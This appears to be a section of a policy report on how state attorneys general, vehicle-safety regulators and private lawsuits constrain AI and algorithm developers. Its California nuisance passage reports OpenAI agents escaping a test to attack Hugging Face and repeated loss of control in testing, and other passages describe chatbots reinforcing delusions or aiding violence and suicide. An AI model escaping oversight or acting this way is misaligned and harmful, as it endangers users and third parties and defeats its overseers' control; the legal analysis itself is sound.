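Campbell alleged that Earnest's underwriting model used the average loan default rate at the college an applicant had attended. Black and Hispanic applicants were more likely to have gone to colleges with high default rates, so the model could count against them even if their own finances were as good as another applicant's. The attorney general also alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models for disparate impact and had automatically turned down some applicants because of their immigration status. The settlement requires the company to test its models and keep records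 of how it governs them.

The average default rate at a college may well help predict whether a borrower will repay, so Earnest might have defended its use in court. The settlement didn't resolve whether that defense would have succeeded. But it shows that a state can still pursue a lender after federal enforcement ends, although $2.5 million from one state is a small sum for a national lender.

The federal government may try to limit such cases. The National Association of Realtors' *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability* notes that the order also directs the attorney general to consider whether federal authority overrides state disparate impact laws. The FTC has since made a similar argument about Colorado's AI law.

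### New York City's unenforced law

New York City has a law written specifically for hiring algorithms. Under Local Law 144, an employer can use an automated hiring tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year, and must tell candidates about the tool, according to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP 2023). The employer must also publish the audit results, including a ratio of selection rates like the one in the call center example. The law sets no passing mark, so an employer can publish a ratio of 50% and keep using the tool.

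The New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, audited the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. His staff examined how the department handled complaints, called the city's 311 hotline posing as members of the public, and repeated the department's own review of 32 companies. The department had found one possible violation at those companies, and the auditors found 17, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The hotline mishandled 75% of the test calls, according to the employment writer N'dure. This may help explain why the department received so few complaints.

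DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) quotes the audit's finding that enforcement was "ineffective". The auditors counted possible violations, not proven ones, and the 32 companies reviewed are a tiny share of the city's employers. But both sets of reviewers looked at the same companies, so the choice of employers can't explain the difference between their counts of one and 17.

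Poor enforcement only partly explains why so few employers publish bias audits. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found published audits for 18. The other 373 had not necessarily broken the law, because Local Law 144 covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. An employer that has a recruiter glance at every score may conclude that it doesn't need an audit, and an outsider can't tell whether that conclusion is right or whether the employer uses a tool at all.

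The department also struggled to identify violations when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to the comptroller's summary, which the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reprinted. The penalties give employers little reason to disclose voluntarily, since a first violation costs at most $500.

Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the auditors made 13 recommendations and the department promised to adopt most of them. More frequent reviews should catch employers that publish an incomplete audit. To catch employers that publish nothing, the department would have to ask them what software they use and check their answers, which takes more staff time than reading a website.

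## Why product safety regulators can act faster on cars than on chatbots

New York City's department struggled to find violations of its hiring law because employers did not have to tell it which software they used. Companies that run driverless cars, by contrast, have to report serious crashes to a federal agency. In California they also need a permit, which the state can restrict before anyone has proved a violation. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that on November 5, 2026, three driverless taxis run by Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, entered a closed construction area on Route 101 near San Francisco. Six days later the state barred Waymo from all its freeways. The FTC's investigation of OpenAI has produced no public charge in more than three years.

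### Crash reports and recalls

Car manufacturers certify their own vehicles without prior approval from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which looks for defects after the cars go on sale. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must tell NHTSA within five working days and offer a free remedy. NHTSA can order a recall, but it has to prove the defect, in court if the company resists, so nearly all recalls are formally voluntary.

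In 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance systems. According to NHTSA, companies had to report a crash within one day of learning about it if someone died or was taken to hospital, an airbag deployed, a vehicle was towed, or a pedestrian or cyclist was involved. The order covers any crash in which the system was on at any point in the previous 30 seconds, so a company can't avoid reporting because the software handed control back to the driver just before impact. In the expected-cost formula, this brings the chance of detection close to one for serious crashes, if companies comply.

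The agency loosened the order in 2025. According to a notice in the Federal Register, companies now have five days to report the most severe crashes and can report others monthly. They must report minor crashes of driverless cars only if property damage exceeds a threshold.

Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal think the order asks for too little. In a June 2026 letter (Office of Senator Markey, 2026), they point out that companies don't have to report how many miles their cars drive, so NHTSA can't calculate crash rates from the reports. The California State Assembly counted 927 crashes reported by autonomous vehicle companies in 12 months, but without the mileage nobody can say whether that is a lot. The order also doesn't require companies to report near misses or traffic violations. None of the Waymo incidents behind the recalls and the freeway ban described below involved a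 reported collision, so crash reports alone would not have revealed them.

### Tesla's slow investigations

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers and brakes while the driver is supposed to watch the road. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), a Tesla using FSD was in a fatal crash on November 28, 2023, and Tesla reported it to the agency seven months later, on June 27, 2024. The next day, Tesla began developing an update to the software that detects when FSD's cameras can't see well. The delay doesn't prove that Tesla broke the reporting order, since the deadline runs from when a company learns of a crash. But NHTSA has a separate inquiry into Tesla's crash reporting, according to Electrek.

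NHTSA opened its investigation of FSD in October 2024 because of four such reports. By March 2026 it had identified nine crashes in conditions such as glare or dust. In the crashes it reviewed, FSD did not recognize the problem or warn the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla's analysis suggested that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine. NHTSA also believed that Tesla might have reported too few crashes because of gaps in its data.

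NHTSA then moved the case to an engineering analysis, which Chakraborty (2026) describes as a required step before it can seek a recall. NHTSA's next demand, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), is much like what an agency would need to ask about a chatbot's safety filter. The agency requests counts of the detection software's correct and mistaken classifications, random samples of the software's training data, and internal messages about a document called "Radar Saves Us" (Tesla began dropping radar in 2021). It also asks why a 2024 update changed a warning from red to yellow and removed the chime.

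Tesla had until August 12 to answer or face a penalty of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations. At the maximum rate, a single violation would cost Tesla about $10 million a year and take more than 13 years to reach the cap, though several at once would reach it sooner. More than three years after the fatal crash, the investigation does not appear to have produced a recall.

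An earlier investigation of Tesla's simpler Autopilot system did end in a recall. NHTSA opened it in August 2021, after a series of crashes into parked emergency vehicles, and Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023. The preliminary stage took ten months, compared with 17 for FSD. In between, NHTSA lost roughly a quarter of its staff, including several specialists in automated driving, but two investigations are too few to show that the cuts caused the delay. The agency is also investigating 58 incidents in which FSD allegedly broke traffic laws, for instance by running red lights.

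### What a permit adds

Under a system the California legislature created in 2012, a company needs permits from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test driverless cars and to deploy them to the public. If the DMV thinks a company's cars are dangerous, it can immediately suspend or restrict a permit. The company then has to show that the problem is fixed, and it bears the cost of any delay. When a regulator has to prove a violation first, the company can keep selling during the legal dispute.

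The DMV used this power in 2023 against Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. On October 2, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. The DMV suspended both of Cruise's driverless permits 22 days later. It considered the cars unsafe and accused Cruise of withholding video of the dragging. Cruise said it had shown the full video. Cruise hired a law firm, which later found that employees had tried to play the video over a poor internet connection and had not pointed out the dragging.

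Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023, and in 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports. The suspension did far more damage, because Cruise could no longer carry passengers without a driver in the state where it had built its business. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, so the suspension was not the only cause.

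California's 2026 order against Waymo was narrower. It stopped the company's driverless service on freeways but let it keep carrying passengers on ordinary streets. The DMV found that the freeway service posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars kept entering active construction zones, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. The department also pointed to a Waymo that had tried to get past highway patrol cars holding back traffic. To return to freeways, Waymo has to provide evidence that its cars can safely handle construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

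Waymo also stopped freeway rides in other states, where the DMV has no authority. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company reports 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers. If that advantage also holds on freeways, the ban could cause some injuries by pushing passengers into cars with human drivers. But the figures are the company's own and cover all its driverless miles, so they don't show how much danger its cars pose to someone repairing a closed lane at night.

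The DMV's case against Tesla is the best evidence that the permit matters. Tesla doesn't need a driverless permit to sell FSD, because FSD requires a supervising driver. In July 2022 the DMV accused Tesla of advertising its driver assistance deceptively, a charge it had to prove at a hearing. The ruling against Tesla came more than three years later, in December 2025, whereas permit cases took the DMV days or weeks. Tesla kept selling cars throughout and avoided a suspension by changing its marketing.

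### How quickly companies and regulators acted

The table gives the time from the first relevant incident to the main action. For the recalls, the incidents are those the manufacturer or NHTSA identified.

| Company and problem | First incident | Action | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tesla Autopilot, emergency vehicles | January 2018 | Recall, December 2023 | Almost six years |
| Cruise, dragged pedestrian | October 2, 2023 | State suspended permits, October 24 | 22 days |
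| Tesla FSD, poor visibility | November 28, 2023 | No known recall | Over three years so far |
| Waymo, stopped school buses | September 22, 2025 | Waymo decided on a recall, December 2 | 71 days |
| Waymo, freeway construction zones | April 11, 2026 | Waymo decided on a recall, June 8 | 58 days |
| Waymo, closed freeway lanes | October 2026 | Waymo announced a recall, November 20 | Up to 50 days |
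| Waymo, Route 101 closure | November 5, 2026 | State barred it from freeways, November 11 | 6 days |

California was slower than the six days suggest. Waymo's cars had driven into freeway construction zones in Phoenix in April and in the San Francisco area on May 18. The DMV had already imposed restrictions after the May incidents, but the state did not impose the ban until November, almost six months after May 18.

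Recalls are also unusually cheap for Waymo, because it owns its cars and can update them remotely. In the school bus case, some cars stopped for a bus and then drove on while its stop arm was still out. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software had wrongly classified the car as blocking traffic. Waymo finished updating the fleet on November 17, two weeks before its safety board decided on a recall, so the recall documented a repair already made. However, NHTSA's investigation of the same behavior had given the company a reason to hurry.

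A quick fix may not work. NHTSA opened a new inquiry into the school bus recall on November 6, 2026. Most of the incidents reported to the agency had happened after the update, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

The freeway fix has a similar history. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records that Waymo took its cars off freeways after seven of them entered construction areas on May 18, updated the software in June and began to return on June 25. But *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports 11 more incidents involving closed lanes between October 1 and November 9. The latest recall keeps the cars off freeways for now. Waymo issued it nine days after California ordered the same thing in the state.

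### Whether a chatbot is a product

Chatbots have no equivalent of the crash report. No federal rule requires a developer to inform a product safety agency when a user hurts himself after a long conversation. A 2025 California law requires the largest developers to report certain critical incidents to the state, but the definition targets catastrophes such as a loss of control over a model, so it excludes most harm to individual users.

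The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) has powers that would be useful for regulating chatbots, but they may not apply. A company must report a potentially dangerous defect to the agency within 24 hours, and the agency can seek a recall. However, the statute defines a consumer product as an "article" sold for use in the home, at school or in recreation. A talking teddy bear clearly qualifies, but a chatbot that people open in a web browser may not, and neither Congress nor the CPSC has settled the question. Courts can decide whether a chatbot is a product for the purposes of a liability suit, but their rulings don't extend the agency's powers.

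The statute also focuses on death, physical injury and illness. The CPSC could use it if a chatbot caused a toy's battery to overheat. Using it against a chatbot that encouraged a teenager's eating disorder would be harder. The disorder is an illness, but the agency would have to argue that a conversation can be a product defect and then show that the conversation caused the harm.

AI toys fall between cars and chatbots. In November 2025 the consumer group PIRG reported that Kumma, a teddy bear with a built-in chatbot, had discussed sexual topics and told testers where to find knives. Within days, the toy's maker, FoloToy, stopped selling it, and OpenAI, whose model it used, cut off the company's access. No safety regulator ordered either step, and FoloToy soon resumed sales.

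Health chatbots are partly outside the product safety system because of a choice by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA regulates software as a medical device if the maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease. A general-purpose chatbot can answer questions about a lump without being a device if the developer doesn't market it for diagnosis. Congress narrowed the definition of a device in 2016 by excluding, among other things, some software that encourages a healthy lifestyle.

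The FDA has also published a list of low-risk tools that may meet the legal definition of a medical device but that it does not intend to regulate, including apps that turn a checklist of symptoms into a list of possible conditions and apps that give psychiatric patients a daily coping exercise. In January 2026 the agency extended this leniency to some software that gives doctors a single recommendation. The FDA's leaders could reverse these policies without a new statute, so here the developer's exposure does depend on the agency's priorities. The leniency makes sense because reviewing every symptom checker would take reviewers away from software that controls insulin pumps. But a policy written for fixed checklists is poorly suited to chatbots, whose answers are not set in advance.

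### Europe's broader law and few AI cases

The EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which took effect in December 2024, is better suited to AI. It requires companies to consider a product's "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities" when assessing its safety, and its preamble mentions the risks that connected products pose to children's mental health. Manufacturers must report serious accidents, and national market surveillance authorities can order recalls and warn one another through a shared alert system.

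The regulation covers any "item" that consumers are likely to use, which leaves some doubt about whether it covers an app sold without a device. No authority is publicly known to have used it to recall a chatbot. National authorities sent more than 4,000 alerts about dangerous products through the shared system in 2024, most often because of dangerous chemicals. An inspector can have a laboratory test a doll for banned plasticizers, but few of these authorities have an established test for what a doll might say to a lonely child after three months of use.

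The best-known European ban on a talking toy predates the regulation and relied on a different law. In 2017 Germany's telecommunications regulator banned My Friend Cayla, a doll that sent children's questions over the internet and spoke the answers. The regulator classified the doll as a disguised listening device and told parents to destroy it. The hidden microphone and wireless connection were sufficient grounds for the ban, so the regulator did not have to judge whether Cayla's answers were safe.

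The EU has since adopted a new toy safety law that explicitly covers children's mental health. It doesn't apply until August 2030. Before then, authorities will have to deal with AI toys mostly under the general regulation and the older toy rules.

### Powers or priorities

A new FTC chair could assign every lawyer in the agency to chatbots and would still have no permit to suspend. This is strong evidence against the idea that a developer's exposure depends mainly on enforcement priorities. California's DMV acted quickly on Waymo and slowly on Tesla with the same staff and much the same leaders, and the biggest difference was what the law required it to prove.

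Regulators surely act faster on cars partly because the problems are easier to see. A video of a taxi among traffic cones needs no expert to explain it, while a harmful conversation is private and its effects are uncertain. But a regulator's speed also depends on its legal powers. Italy's data protection authority took only ten days to act against ChatGPT in 2023, because the GDPR lets an authority stop the use of personal data before a case is over.

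Priorities matter even when a regulator has strong powers. In 2021, NHTSA used investigative powers that Congress had granted decades earlier to order companies to report crashes, and different leaders loosened the order four years later. The FTC may be able to get similar reports for chatbots under existing law. Section 6(b), which it used to study companion chatbots, also lets it demand annual reports, so it could try to make large developers report serious harm to users every year. It hasn't done so, and only a legislature could go further and require a permit.

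## Who acts when national regulators do not

Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reports that in September 2026 Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors. That would be something close to a permit system, which chatbots lack. No federal agency has publicly sought anything like it. At least eleven states have sued OpenAI, and *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports dozens of private suits against it. If these cases can impose real costs, a developer gains much less from a lenient FTC.

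### What a state attorney general can do

Every state has a consumer protection statute, often worded much like Section 5. Unlike the FTC, a state can usually seek a civil penalty for a first violation. Florida is asking for up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). If a court counted each of 50,000 misled households as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $500 million.

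State lawsuits against Meta have led to large penalties and a large settlement. A New Mexico jury imposed $375 million in penalties because the company had told the public that its platforms were safe for children, and a judge added $567 million in other relief. In August 2026, Meta settled with nearly every state for up to $18 billion (Levy 2026, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*). The maximum is roughly twice what European data protection authorities have imposed in GDPR fines since 2018.

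States can also share the work of an investigation. In June 2026, a few days after OpenAI made a confidential filing to sell shares to the public, 42 state attorneys general jointly opened an investigation into how it protects children and other users and how it handles data (Stan (2026), in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*). The timing makes the investigation more damaging for OpenAI, because it will have to describe serious legal risks to investors.

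A small state that can't spare ten lawyers for a case can hire a private firm, often for a share of what the state recovers. This largely solves the staffing problem, but a firm paid that way has more reason to pursue a large penalty than a change to the product.

Voters elect the attorney general in 43 states, and many attorneys general go on to run for governor or senator. They therefore have a political reason to sue a famous company over harm to children, but little political reason to help someone whose loan application a bank's model has wrongly scored. Massachusetts did, however, pursue the student lender Earnest.

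### Pieces Technologies and its error rate

Texas brought a modest case against Pieces Technologies, one of the first state cases about generative AI. The Dallas company sells hospitals software that summarizes patients' records, and it advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one per 100,000. Attorney General Ken Paxton alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate and might have misled hospitals, in violation of the state's deceptive trade practices law.

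An error rate that low is very hard to establish. Even if doctors checked 300,000 summaries and found no severe errors, they could only just be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 100,000.

Pieces settled in September 2024. It denied any violation and paid no penalty, but agreed for five years to explain how it calculates its accuracy figures and to tell customers about the known risks of its products. The FTC reached a similar settlement with Workado a few months later. For a small company that exaggerates how accurate its products are, it may therefore matter little which of the two enforcers acts first.

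### Florida's suit against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026. The state accuses them of suppressing safety warnings and falsely assuring users that ChatGPT was safe (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026). Its ten counts also include negligence, strict liability and public nuisance. Florida wants to hold Altman personally liable and seeks damages, restitution, the surrender of profits and penalties (Route Fifty, *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit*, 2026). It also wants an order against collecting minors' data without parental consent (EPIC, *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Separately, state prosecutors opened a criminal investigation after reading the ChatGPT conversations of a man who had killed two people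 at Florida State University.

OpenAI first moved Florida's lawsuit to federal court, arguing that it raised federal questions because the state had cited the federal children's privacy statute in support of its claims (WQCS, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*, 2026). Florida called the argument "preposterous" and an attempt to delay (Mealey's, *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It*, 2026). In September the judge sent the case back to state court because she had no jurisdiction over it (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026). The dispute over which court should hear the case took about two months.

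On September 28 Florida asked for a temporary injunction. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports that the state relied partly on news of tens of thousands of security incidents involving models from OpenAI and Anthropic, most of which are not known to have caused harm outside the companies. OpenAI answered that it was committed to working with states on rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". The company had just paused training of its most capable models until it could add safeguards. A judge might see the pause as a reason not to intervene, or as an admission that the danger is real. No ruling on the request is publicly known.

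Florida will have difficulty getting the ban on minors. In August 2025 a federal judge refused to let the same attorney general enforce a social media law against Snapchat, because the law was probably unconstitutional (Bloomberg Government's *Florida Bid to Ban Kids From Snapchat Blocked by Federal Court* (2025)). An appeals court later viewed the law more favorably in a related case. But the Snapchat request at least relied on a statute about children's accounts, whereas Florida now wants a judge to base a similar ban on a general law against deception.

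### The October suits

On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans. The states coordinated the suits and share counsel, and their complaints contain long identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

The main charge is that OpenAI called ChatGPT safe, especially when addressing parents, while the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, reinforced delusions and sometimes helped people plan violence or suicide. The states cite the 12+ and 13+ age ratings OpenAI claimed for its app and the company's unfulfilled promise to devote more computing power to safety research. As in the FTC's cases about promised earnings, a jury can simply compare what the company promised with what it did.

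The states are asking for penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. Some also want courts to restrict OpenAI's development of self-improving models unless it can show the models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). This is a highly unusual request under a consumer statute. Researchers have no accepted test of whether a model is aligned, so a judge who granted the request would have to create one or appoint someone to do it. An appeals court could reject such an order as too vague, as one did with the FTC's order against LabMD.

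OpenAI responded that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and reminders to take a break. It had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, and Levy notes that all the states' examples may predate it. If so, OpenAI has a better argument against an injunction than against penalties for its earlier statements. The watchdog group Common Sense Media reported that some of the new protections didn't work as intended. None of the eight courts appears to have ruled on the merits.

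Texas followed on October 23 with a suit against OpenAI. The state wants $10,000 per violation, according to WBAP's *Paxton Sues OpenAI And Sam Altman Over Suicide Claims* (2026), and has also asked for a court-appointed evaluator to approve new models. *Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (Klibanoff, 2026) notes that Paxton was then running for the US Senate with heavy financial support from Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with OpenAI. Texas had taken no action against Musk over xAI's chatbot, Grok, although people had used it to make pornographic fakes of real people.

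This doesn't prove that Paxton sued OpenAI to please a donor. He had also sued or settled with Meta, TikTok, Snapchat and Roblox, and nine other states had already sued OpenAI. But an attorney general can bring a case without a commission's vote, and the public can't easily find out why he sued one chatbot developer rather than another.

### When the victims are not customers

California chose a different legal theory. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes an attack by hundreds of agents over about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. According to the state, OpenAI later admitted losing control of its agents more than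 80 times during testing.

Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state sued in mid-November. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the whole public, such as the right to safe roads. California argues that this includes the right to computer networks free from attack by runaway AI agents. The people affected need not have bought anything or read any advertisement. Public nuisance law therefore fills a gap left by consumer law and by the market, since a company's reputation usually suffers little when it hurts people who are not its customers.

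Courts disagree about how far nuisance law extends. California's courts applied it to makers of lead paint, who eventually paid $305 million, while Oklahoma's highest court refused in 2021 to apply it to an opioid manufacturer. OpenAI can argue that a state shouldn't use an old doctrine about blocked roads and foul smells to control how a research laboratory is run. California can reply that it objects to the break-ins, not the research.

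The investigation also shows that a subpoena can achieve little, and that a large developer can resist state investigators about as well as federal ones. California complains that OpenAI answered with public blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Alabama had issued its own subpoena over the same attack in August, according to the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026).

States could bring a different kind of claim over Grok. *Attorney General Mayes Announces Investigation into X’s AI Chatbot*, from the Arizona Attorney General's Office, concerns reports of sexual images, including images of children, like those that prompted the Irish inquiry. Such images can be illegal whatever the company promised about safety, so a state would not need to prove that its advertising was misleading. California is also investigating. Kentucky's January 2026 suit against Character Technologies,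 the maker of Character.AI, is closer to the OpenAI cases because it concerns harm to children and the company's assurances about safety.

### Private injury suits

A private plaintiff needs an injury of their own, and product liability law generally doesn't compensate someone who was only disappointed by a product. Injury suits against chatbot companies therefore mostly involve deaths, suicide attempts and violence. By Bernard and Hendrix's count, the advocacy group Tech Justice Law and its partners had filed a dozen suits against OpenAI in California's courts before adding four more on October 14. The courts have combined many of them into one coordinated proceeding.

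The first prominent case was against Character Technologies. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot that played a character from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google, which had licensed the company's technology and hired the founders. Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words and users' right to receive them.

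In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. She declined at that stage to hold that a language model's output is speech. She also treated the app as a product for Garcia's complaints about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for her complaints about ideas expressed in the conversations. That distinction is easy to apply to an age check but much harder to apply to a chatbot's tendency to agree with whatever a depressed teenager writes, because that tendency is both a design choice and the content of the conversation.

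Causation is probably the best defense in these cases. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, which breaks the link to anyone else's negligence. When the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his death, the company replied that he had been at risk for years, had broken its usage rules and had received more than 100 suggestions from ChatGPT to seek help. A state seeking a penalty for a false safety claim generally doesn't have to prove that ChatGPT caused any particular death, so this defense is much less useful against an attorney general.

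In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas. They did not disclose the terms, so other developers can't use the settlements to estimate how much a death is likely to cost them. No jury or appeals court in those cases decided whether a chatbot is a product or whether its words are protected speech.

The families' lawsuits probably helped change the product. In November 2025, while the cases were pending, Character.AI stopped letting minors hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots. The company was also under other pressure, since the FTC had begun studying companion chatbots two months earlier and legislators were threatening new laws. Few of the FTC's own AI orders have required as large a change.

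Private suits constrain developers much less when many people each lose a little. OpenAI's terms send most disputes with American users to arbitration and rule out class actions. Someone who loses $300 because of bad tax advice from ChatGPT will rarely find a lawyer to arbitrate the claim. The terms don't bind a state or the family of a shooting victim who never used ChatGPT, and children can often get out of their contracts.

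Private enforcement can cost a developer more than any regulator has when plaintiffs can sue together and a statute sets the damages. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. That was a copyright case, and plaintiffs rarely get such favorable terms under consumer or injury law.

### Europe's new liability rules

EU legislation has settled part of the argument about products. The revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products marketed after December 9, 2026, expressly includes software, however the company supplies it. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between the two, but not that the developer was careless. If the developer refuses to disclose relevant evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective. If technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively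 difficult to prove, the court must also presume it once the claimant has shown that it is likely. The developer can rebut either presumption.

A claimant no longer needs to understand the model as well as its developer does, and this change could matter more than a higher maximum fine. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, property damage and lost personal data. It does not by itself cover discrimination, privacy violations or purely financial losses, so an Italian whom a chatbot falsely calls a fraudster still has to rely on other law.

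A developer may also argue that a chatbot's answer is information and that information is not a product. The EU's highest court accepted a similar argument in 2021. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on sore joints for two to five hours, when the author meant minutes, and a reader suffered a toxic reaction. The court held that wrong advice does not make a newspaper a defective product. A chatbot's maker could cite this ruling, while an injured user would reply that the software itself failed by generating dangerous advice. National courts will have to decide, which may take years.

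### Federal attempts to override state law

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, and a later attempt to attach a similar ban to the annual defense bill failed. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The same order led to the FTC's argument that Section 5 can override some of those laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a statute, but Congress does not appear to have passed one.

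Federal efforts to override state law aim mainly at laws written for AI, such as Colorado's, which xAI is challenging in a lawsuit that the Justice Department has joined. The House's ban exempted general laws that treat AI like comparable technology, and the White House proposal would also let states keep enforcing general consumer and child protection law. The suits against OpenAI rest largely on such law, so they might survive even a successful federal override.

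The White House also wants to stop states from penalizing developers for other people's unlawful use of their models, which could remove the allegations about mass shooters from the states' lawsuits. The states are suing under general statutes, but some of the orders they want would regulate AI development directly. A developer could argue that a court-appointed evaluator with a veto over new models amounts to an AI law.

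A federal judge returned Florida's case against OpenAI to state court, holding that federal law had not taken over the subject so completely that a federal court had to hear the case. OpenAI can still argue before the state judge that the federal children's privacy statute blocks some of Florida's claims.

### Many enforcers or many copies of one

Suppose twelve officials can each sue a developer, and each has a 10% chance of doing so. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one sues is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%, so a developer that has won over the FTC would still probably be sued. But if all twelve wait for the same law firm to offer them the same complaint, the chance stays near 10%, however many officials there are.

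The eight attorneys general who sued in October shared counsel and filed largely identical complaints, so their suits were closer to one decision than eight. The states took their legal theory from the litigation against Meta. The copying has continued elsewhere, and Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, expected Florida's suit to give other plaintiffs a model to follow.

A new FTC chair can quickly end a federal investigation, but to end the suits against it, OpenAI would have to persuade or defeat eleven attorneys general from both parties and then deal with the injured families' claims. This is good evidence that legal exposure is hard to end once cases have begun, and the Workday litigation also supports this. Meta's settlement shows that a rich company can settle nearly all the state claims at once, but for more than any federal agency has obtained from an AI developer.

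The other reading, that state and private suits only move the choice of priorities to different people, better explains who gets sued. OpenAI fairly complains that the states want rules for one company. The states point out that ChatGPT has nearly half of the American chatbot market, which is a good reason to start there, but market share doesn't explain why Texas left Grok alone while Arizona investigated it. Claimants' lawyers also choose their cases, and they have good reason to prefer one about a teenager who died and left a long chat history to one about 10,000 people who each got slightly worse medical advice.

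In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan sees a new willingness among attorneys general to act quickly against AI developers. Most states still have not sued one over a chatbot, and their residents won't share in any penalties that Florida or Iowa wins. Those residents may benefit anyway if the product changes, because a developer that must build better age checks for eleven states will probably find it easier to use them in all fifty.
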